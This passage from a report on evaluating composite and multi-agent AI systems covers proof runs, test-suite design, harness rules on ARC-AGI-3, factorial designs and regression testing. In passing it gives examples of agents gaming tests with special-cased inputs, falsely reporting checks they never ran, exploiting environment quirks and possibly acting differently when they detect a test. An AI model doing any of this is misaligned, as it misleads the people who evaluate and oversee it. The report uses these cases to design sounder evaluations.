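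Hardware caused some of the failures. When Martin and colleagues ran agents on one shared machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to be stopped or restarted because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the 1,000-agent run, each agent had its own virtual machine. Differences between the two kinds of run would therefore partly reflect the hardware, so it belongs in the description of a configuration.

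### What one success establishes

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 was more ambitious, because no published solution existed for the agents to follow. About 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit for the proof is disputed. In Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Like the 47 lemmas, a promising method supplied at the start would shorten the search, so whether the agents had one affects what the run shows about them.

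A success of this kind shows that a particular system, with the help it had, can do the task. A computer-checked proof leaves little doubt about the result itself. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* states that the September proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. One such run refutes the expectation that the job would take years.

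However, this result supports conclusions only about similar tasks. Kevin Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalization can now do. The task also suited a team unusually well. Martin and colleagues chose it partly because the work can be split up, and every agent can immediately check in Lean whether its proof is correct. Few tasks in law or management have either advantage.

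One success is weak evidence of a system's failure rate. If a system succeeds at its only attempt at some kind of problem, the result rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence, because a system with a 5% success rate would succeed one time in twenty. If the developer had tried 20 such problems and reported only a success, the true rate could be as low as 0.3%. Reports are therefore much more informative when they include failed attempts, as both Fermat reports do in part.

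The cost of solving similar problems is also uncertain. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, the November run's output would cost about $80,000. Input tokens would add to that, and rereading accounted for most of the extra cost of Vals AI's much smaller teams. The next theorem might cost a tenth as much or a hundred times as much, and the agents would probably not have 47 lemmas from an earlier project to use.

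A success with 1,000 agents also doesn't show that the task needed 1,000. Showing that would require a matched baseline, such as 100 agents on separate machines with the same model, statements, lemmas and total token allowance. If the 100 also finished, but more slowly, the other 900 would have added only speed. A single agent with the whole allowance would be a stricter test, but at 50 tokens a second it would take more than a year to write 2 billion tokens.

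## How an evaluation suite for composite systems could be built

A good suite starts from the claim that its scores should support, because most questions about composite systems, such as whether a task needed 1,000 agents, require a comparison planned in advance. Nobody has yet built a complete suite of this kind. Several of the steps below come from published proposals and the rules of existing competitions, while the four layers of tests and the numbers for the research assistant are this report's synthesis.

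### Starting from the claim

The company that built the research assistant might want to make any of these claims:

- The assistant answers its analysts' questions correctly at least 80% of the time, for less than $2 each.
- Model B is a better drafting model than model A.
- The assistant is safe to connect to other firms' agents.

The first claim is about one whole configuration, the second is about one component, and the third is about a group of systems. The company's 200 research questions can support the first claim. They support the second only if the company also varies the parts around the model, and they provide almost no evidence about the third.

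Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, describe an evaluation as a procedure that turns evidence into judgements. In an exam, the evidence is the final answers. For a system that acts over many steps, the evidence has to include traces of those steps, because each action changes what the system encounters next. When Xuan and colleagues mapped existing interactive benchmarks, they found that many record traces but use them only to decide whether the task succeeded. Few measure whether a system recovers from a mistake.

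*Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) gives a simple check on whether a score can support a claim. Let M be the score and φ the property that the claim is about. If two systems A and B can have M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B), the score does not identify the property. In one of the paper's examples, two agents fix a bug and pass all the tests, but agent A has written special cases for the tested inputs, while agent B has repaired the algorithm. The pass rate cannot support the claim that an agent repairs software well, so testers need further evidence, such as hidden tests or an analysis of the edits. They can do this check before writing any tasks, by trying to imagine a bad system that would get a good score.

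### Declaring the system

The developer should then declare what the testers are about to test. For the research assistant, a declaration might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Six components; forecasts bought from another firm's agent are part of the test conditions |
| Versions | Exact model versions and settings, standing instructions, scaffold code, date of the search index |
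| Starting state | Empty memory, or a copy of the memory after six months of use |
| Permissions | May read the document collection and run code; may not send email or buy anything |
| Human help | None during a run; an engineer adjusted the instructions on 40 practice questions |
| Budget | One attempt, 2 million tokens, $5 and 20 minutes per question |

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, already has submitters declare what they tested. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each published result lists the submitter, the software and the number and type of processors, with links to further details and the code. It also shows whether customers can buy or rent the system now or it is still experimental. MLCommons requires submitters to describe the system in a machine-readable file and has rules on the source code that others need to replicate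 the results.

A declaration can also be executable. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025) describes a format in which one file defines an agent. Its developers ran the same files in four agent-building packages, on three benchmarks, to compare accuracy and speed. This is a good test of whether a file is complete, because if an agent behaves differently in two packages, something important is missing from the file. A declaration also needs to list the packages' built-in defaults, which made a large difference in MASEval's experiment. It should list the hardware and the software that serves the models too. *Benchmarking Compound AI Applications for Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Samuthrsindh, Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) points out that choices at each of these levels can affect both performance and cost.

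The entries on permissions and human help matter a great deal for agents, but less for speed benchmarks. The two Fermat projects are hard to compare partly because they received different human direction. Some entries will have to be marked "unknown", such as the model behind another firm's forecast. The company can still publish the score in that case, but the score holds only for the dates of the test.

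### Single components and the interfaces between them

Component tests form the bottom layer. They need few resources and show which part needs repair, such as a retriever that misses relevant passages, but they miss every failure that depends on the other components. Testers can reduce this weakness by taking the inputs from traces of the whole system instead of choosing them by hand. They should also keep the result for each item so they can see whether two components fail on the same questions.

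The next layer tests the interfaces, where one component passes its output to another. Testers check that normal outputs arrive complete and in the right format, then introduce faults. In the research assistant, the retriever could return nothing, or a table of yen prices labelled "dollars". The code tool could stop responding, or the memory could supply another user's preference. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists malformed outputs and unavailable tools among the risks for agents. But *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey, finds that even the richer agent benchmarks lack criteria for acceptable behaviour after a change, a handoff or a tool failure.

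For each fault, testers should record whether the system detected it, whether the system still finished the task, and what damage the system did in the meantime. They should also include some surprising but correct inputs, because otherwise a system that rejects everything unusual would get a perfect score.

Whether robustness to faults is worth a lower normal score depends on how often faults occur. Suppose assistant X answers 90% of questions correctly with clean inputs and 30% with faulty ones, while assistant Y manages 84% and 70%. X is better if 5% of real questions involve a fault, with 87% correct overall against 83%, but Y is better if 25% do, with about 80% against 75%. They are equal at a fault rate of about 13%. A single robustness score would hide this dependence on the fault rate, so testers should report the two conditions separately and estimate the fault rate from logs of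 real use.

Interface tests find only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. Planted faults may also be unusually easy to notice, as inserted errors were in the work on failure logs. Faults copied from real logs are therefore better test material than invented ones.

### Whole tasks that need several components

Whole-task tests run everything together, so they can detect interactions that the lower layers miss. Many existing tasks are poor tests of a composite system, though, because a model can do them alone. A better task makes several components necessary. For the research assistant, it could be a question with these features:

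- The prices come from a private report written after the model's training, so the assistant has to retrieve it.
- The calculation covers 5,000 rows, which calls for the code tool.
- The user said last week that all prices should be adjusted for inflation, and the question doesn't repeat this.
- One summary table in the report contradicts the detailed figures, and the checker should notice.

Testers then need to confirm that the task requires these parts. They can replace each component in turn with a trivial default, such as a retriever that returns nothing, and keep the task only if the full system can succeed and the reduced versions fail. This takes many runs, because a reduced system with a 30% chance of success on each run will fail three times in a row 34% of the time. Three failures are therefore weak evidence that it can't do the task. Ten failures in a row would happen only 3% of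 the time.

The suite's builders should also give the task to one agent with all the tools. If that agent succeeds, the task needs several components but not several agents, so results on it cannot support a claim about the value of a team. Someone should also solve the task by hand, or at least check a reference solution, because a task can be hard only because it is broken, as the Harbor Index's reviewers often found.

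Tasks chosen in this way favour composite systems by design. They can show that a system combines its parts successfully, but not how often its users need it to. The company should therefore also keep a random sample of real questions and score it separately. It should repeat the screening when a much better model appears, since the new model may not need some of the parts.

The result of a whole task does not show which component failed or whether the process was sound. Xuan and colleagues recommend reporting the outcome, the process and the risks along the way separately, with any combined score only as a summary. How testers measure the process should depend on the system. Singapore AISI suggests testing for the exact sequence of tool calls when an agent follows a fixed workflow. An agent that chooses its own route could do good work and still fail that test, so testers should look at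 milestones and the final state instead. The institute also advises comparing what an agent did with what it says it did, which would catch an assistant that reports a check it never ran.

### Groups of systems

In the top layer, the system interacts with other systems that it doesn't control. The research assistant might negotiate the price of a forecast with a seller's agent, or share a limited search service with nine other assistants. Only tests of this kind can detect price-fixing, overloaded services, or a false report that spreads from one company to the next.

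The result of a group test depends on which other agents the testers choose. A buyer agent that does well against one seller's agent may have learned that agent's habits, so Xuan and colleagues recommend checking whether conclusions hold with different counterparts. Testers could start with scripted counterparts, which are cheap and repeatable, and then move on to agents based on several different models. Group tests still miss behaviour that appears only in larger populations or among owners with motives that nobody simulated. They are also expensive, and one pass through MAMUBench takes billions of tokens, so a developer will probably run these tests before a major release and not after every change.

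### Fixed and free scaffolds

The designers of a suite that ranks systems from many developers have to decide whether to let those developers use their own scaffolds. MLPerf's organizers faced a similar choice and created two divisions. The *closed* division requires the same model as the reference implementation, so that buyers can compare hardware platforms or software frameworks directly. The *open* division allows a different model or retraining, to encourage new ideas. Under MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, anyone who compares results from the two has to identify what would have disqualified the open result from the closed division.

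For composite systems, the equivalent of the closed division would fix the scaffold, tools and budget and let only the model change. The open division would accept any system that stays within the budget and declares its parts. Another competition could compare scaffolds by fixing the model and letting the scaffold change.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, has had to work out such rules for ARC-AGI-3, its set of grid games without instructions. Its main leaderboard originally excluded custom scaffolds because, The Decoder reports, the foundation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence rather than the human intelligence built into a system for one kind of task. A test with Duke University supported this concern. Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made scaffold scored 97.1% on a game that the scaffold's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

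But a plain scaffold also affects scores. ARC-AGI-3's official scaffold discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and replacing the deletions with summaries raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its own products use these settings, so the higher figure probably better reflects the model its customers get.

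ARC Prize now reports results from two scaffolds. The *Standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the developer's own features for managing the context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and, to the nearest $100, total costs on games that are not public:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
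|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows the same comparison across all developers, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The second reason is a view about what AGI should be, and someone who expects AGI to be a composite system has no reason to insist that it manage without its usual memory.

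ARC Prize accepts purpose-built systems on its Community Leaderboard and in a Kaggle competition. It reviews the leaderboard entries lightly and verifies only a few exceptional open-source ones. The Kaggle competition strictly limits computing power, and entrants must publish their code to win a prize. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists the competition's entries as a separate category. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%.

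A free competition tests whole systems, which are what people use, and gives credit for a better memory or checker, which a fixed scaffold does not. If the code is open, other researchers can also take a winning system apart and swap its components. The main drawbacks are that the richest entrant can buy the best score and that developers may tune their systems to the test. Limits on hardware and time address the first problem, and private tasks help with the second. Both problems are smaller in a fixed competition, but it can favour whichever model suits the scaffold. Testers could reduce that advantage by running every model in three or four scaffolds.

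Separate competitions help only if people keep the results apart. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press, including The Next Web itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

### Testing 16 configurations instead of 64

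A developer also has to choose among the configurations of its own system. If the company has an old and a new version of each of the research assistant's six components, there are 2⁶ = 64 configurations. Testing them all on 50 tasks, with three runs of each task, takes 9,600 runs and costs $19,200 at $2 per run. A *fractional factorial design* tests a carefully chosen subset of the configurations. Testing 16 of them takes 2,400 runs and costs $4,800.

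To choose the 16, the company lists every combination of old and new versions for four components: the planner, the retriever, the drafting model and the code tool. Two rules then determine the other components:

- Use the new memory if an odd number of the planner, retriever and drafting model are new.
- Use the new checker if an odd number of the retriever, drafting model and code tool are new.

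Each component is new in eight of the 16 configurations and old in the other eight. For any two components, each of the four combinations of versions appears four times. The 16 include the all-old and all-new assistants, which the company would want to test anyway.

The average effect of a new component is the mean score of the eight configurations that include it minus the mean score of the eight that don't, with 1,200 runs in each group. For these 50 tasks, chance differences between runs give this difference a standard error of at most 2 percentage points, compared with 1 point in the full experiment.

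The price of the saving is that some effects become impossible to tell apart. The 15 interactions between pairs of components fall into seven groups, and the experiment measures only the sum of the interactions in each group:

| Interactions that the 16 configurations cannot separate |
|---|
| planner × retriever, drafting model × memory |
| planner × drafting model, retriever × memory |
| planner × code tool, memory × checker |
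| planner × checker, code tool × memory |
| retriever × code tool, drafting model × checker |
| retriever × checker, drafting model × code tool |
| planner × memory, retriever × drafting model, code tool × checker |

Suppose the company measures an interaction of 12 points for the fifth group. The new checker may work especially well with the new drafting model, or the new retriever may return tables that the new code tool handles better. The 12 points could also be the sum of 20 from one pair and −8 from the other. If the two interactions were 12 and −12, they would cancel and the company would measure no interaction. Average effects are mixed with three-way interactions in a similar way. The measured effect of the planner, for example, includes any three-way interaction of the retriever, drafting model and memory. Researchers usually assume that three-way interactions are small, but there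 is little evidence on whether this is true of AI systems.

If one group of interactions looks important, the company can run the same 16 configurations again with the other version of the checker in each. This brings the total to 32 configurations and 4,800 runs, half the number needed to test every configuration. Each interaction between two components that involves the checker or the code tool can then be estimated separately from the others, and only three pairs of interactions still can't be told apart. Directly testing the four combinations of drafting model and checker, with everything else fixed, would take only 600 runs, but the standard error of the interaction could be as high as 8 points, which is too large to settle a question about a 12-point interaction.

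The best of the 64 configurations may not be among the 16 tested. The company can use the estimated effects to predict which configuration is best, but should then test that configuration on new tasks before relying on the prediction. The design also requires a system with fixed slots for its components, so it does not suit an agent that decides how many helpers to start. A developer can still vary the limit on helpers.

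### Retesting after a change

When the company replaces the retriever, it should rerun the retriever's own tests, the interface tests on either side of it, and a *regression set*, a fixed collection of whole tasks that the assistant could do before. It does not need to repeat the rest of the suite. If the earlier experiment showed that the retriever interacts strongly with another component, such as the drafting model, the company should also reconsider its choice of that component.

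A regression set easily misses rare faults. If a change breaks 2% of all tasks, a random set of 100 contains at least one broken task 87% of the time, and a set of 30 only 45% of the time. The company should therefore add every serious failure from real use to the set. It also needs to run the set on a schedule, because an outside supplier may alter a model without changing its name.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) includes a small benchmark with useful ideas for retesting. Its four specifications each describe an agent with branching conversations and tools. Each has a second version that tests how well a developer handles changed requirements. The developer cannot see 40% to 60% of the tests. Each specification also lists five to seven realistic ways the agent could go wrong. Testers can use such a list to check the tests by deliberately breaking the agent in one of these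 ways. If it still passes, the tests are too weak.

The benchmark generates new tests for each trial unless the tester fixes the random seed. New tasks protect against memorised answers, but one set may be harder than the next. Suppose the old assistant scored 78% in spring, and on a new set in autumn it scores 69% while the new assistant scores 74%. The new assistant is 5 percentage points better on the same tasks, but comparing its score with the spring result would suggest a decline. Testers should therefore keep a working copy of the old assistant and run both on the same new tasks.

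ARC Prize requires the companies whose models it tests not to keep its private tasks, and it releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year. It also compares scores on public and private tasks, which may differ by no more than 15 points for a submitted ARC-AGI-3 system. These measures protect the tasks, but Xuan and colleagues warn that an agent may also exploit a predictable simulated user or a quirk of the environment. They recommend private environments as well as private tasks, and a closer look at any run that succeeds with suspiciously little effort.

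### Cost, time and closed environments

Singapore AISI recommends reporting response time and cost per successful task along with accuracy. Cost per success should not replace accuracy, because it leaves out the work of finding and correcting failures. An assistant that costs $2 per question and answers 70% correctly costs $2.86 per correct answer, while one that costs $0.80 and answers 35% correctly costs $2.29. The second is cheaper per correct answer but fails on 65% of questions, compared with 30% for the first.

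Testers can't predict the cost of a run from its settings alone. In the Standard harness, Astra's run without reasoning effort cost almost twice as much as its run at maximum effort. ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000, but every run in the table above cost more, so the limit evidently has exceptions. Its policy is to use a single run, which saves money but makes some results hard to interpret. Astra scored 35.2% without reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort, and with only one run of each, testers can't tell how much of that difference is chance.

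Agents that act on the real world during a test can also do harm, for example by placing real orders during a shopping task on a live website.

A closed test environment prevents such harm and makes runs repeatable. It also keeps the tasks secret, which is ARC Prize's stated reason for not allowing web search. Making the environment realistic is difficult. Singapore AISI advises testers to reproduce the system's real tools, memory, filters and connections, but isolate them from live services. For the research assistant, that could mean a stored copy of part of the web, a simulated email server and a scripted seller of forecasts. The stored copy will slowly go out of date, and the assistant might behave differently if it detects that the environment is artificial. A company that needs to know how its system handles today's web could add a small live test with read-only access and a person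 watching.

### Four proposals compared

*Evaluating Compound AI Systems through Behaviors, Not Benchmarks* (Bhagat, Shastry and colleagues, 2025) presents the most automated of the recent proposals. Its framework, from Fujitsu's research laboratory in India, begins with short descriptions of what a system should do. On the framework's project page, these have the form "Given, When, Then". One for the research assistant could be: given a user who has just asked about battery prices since 2010, when the user asks "and solar?", then the assistant gives solar prices for the same period. Language models and human experts write many such descriptions. A selection procedure then picks a varied subset, giving each description less credit the more it resembles those already chosen. Software turns each selected description into questions and answers based on the company's documents.

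Systems failed the generated tests about twice as often as they failed human-made datasets. This shows that the generated tests are harder, but not that they are closer to real use. Faulty reference answers would also raise the failure rate. A comparison with failures from real logs would be more convincing.

The Fujitsu framework and the Singapore guidance both start from a particular use. That makes their results relevant to the company deploying the system but hard to compare with anyone else's, and Singapore AISI lists comparability as an open problem. Xuan and colleagues want to keep tests varied but standardise the reporting, so testers would report each benchmark's starting conditions, permitted actions, stopping rules and method of resetting the environment. This helps readers see when two scores can't be compared, but the tests behind those scores would still differ.

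Cherep and colleagues care more about why a system acts as it does, so they recommend changing one feature of the environment at a time. In their earlier work on shopping agents, software altered web pages before they reached the agent, so that the same product appeared with a different price or rating. The agents were much more sensitive than human shoppers to every feature tested. Such experiments give strong evidence about causes, but each covers only a narrow question.

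The proposals therefore suit different stages. Xuan and colleagues' list is most useful for planning a suite, and the Fujitsu method for producing many tests quickly. Controlled changes can then explain a suspicious result, and the Singapore guidance helps with the decision to deploy. That guidance recommends treating some failures, such as a leak of private data, as disqualifying whatever the average score. Only the Fujitsu proposal includes a measured comparison with existing tests. For a system that claims to be general, a developer would have to sample many uses, including some it had not planned for, instead of starting from one.

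### Whether system scores only reward engineering

Critics of free scaffolds object that a high score may reflect the engineers' skill more than the AI's ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much engineering an entry can involve. Frieder compressed an open 176-billion-parameter model to fit on limited hardware, changed the software that serves it, and trained a smaller model to speed it up. In ARC-AGI-3, the agents test ideas about each game in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours. Frieder attributes this score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

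The objection matters little to a buyer. A company that needs correct answers can accept them from a well-engineered assistant, just as someone choosing a car doesn't discount its performance because engineers worked on it. The objection matters when someone uses the score as evidence of *general* ability. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game but zero on the unfamiliar one, so the high score was not evidence of general ability.

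The remedy is to test systems on tasks that their engineers could not have prepared for. The testers reveal or write these tasks only after the developer has submitted the finished system. The difference between the system's scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks is a rough measure of how much its performance depends on preparation. The winner of the Kaggle competition scored 72.56% on private games, so some engineering does generalise to unfamiliar tasks. But those games share one format, and a broader claim would need tasks in formats that the engineers had never seen.

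Who does the engineering also matters. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own tools during the games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. Those programs count towards the system's ability in a way that a human engineer's maze program would not. Readers can make this distinction if human help is declared, and a test with a new format shows whether the system can build what it needs without its engineers.
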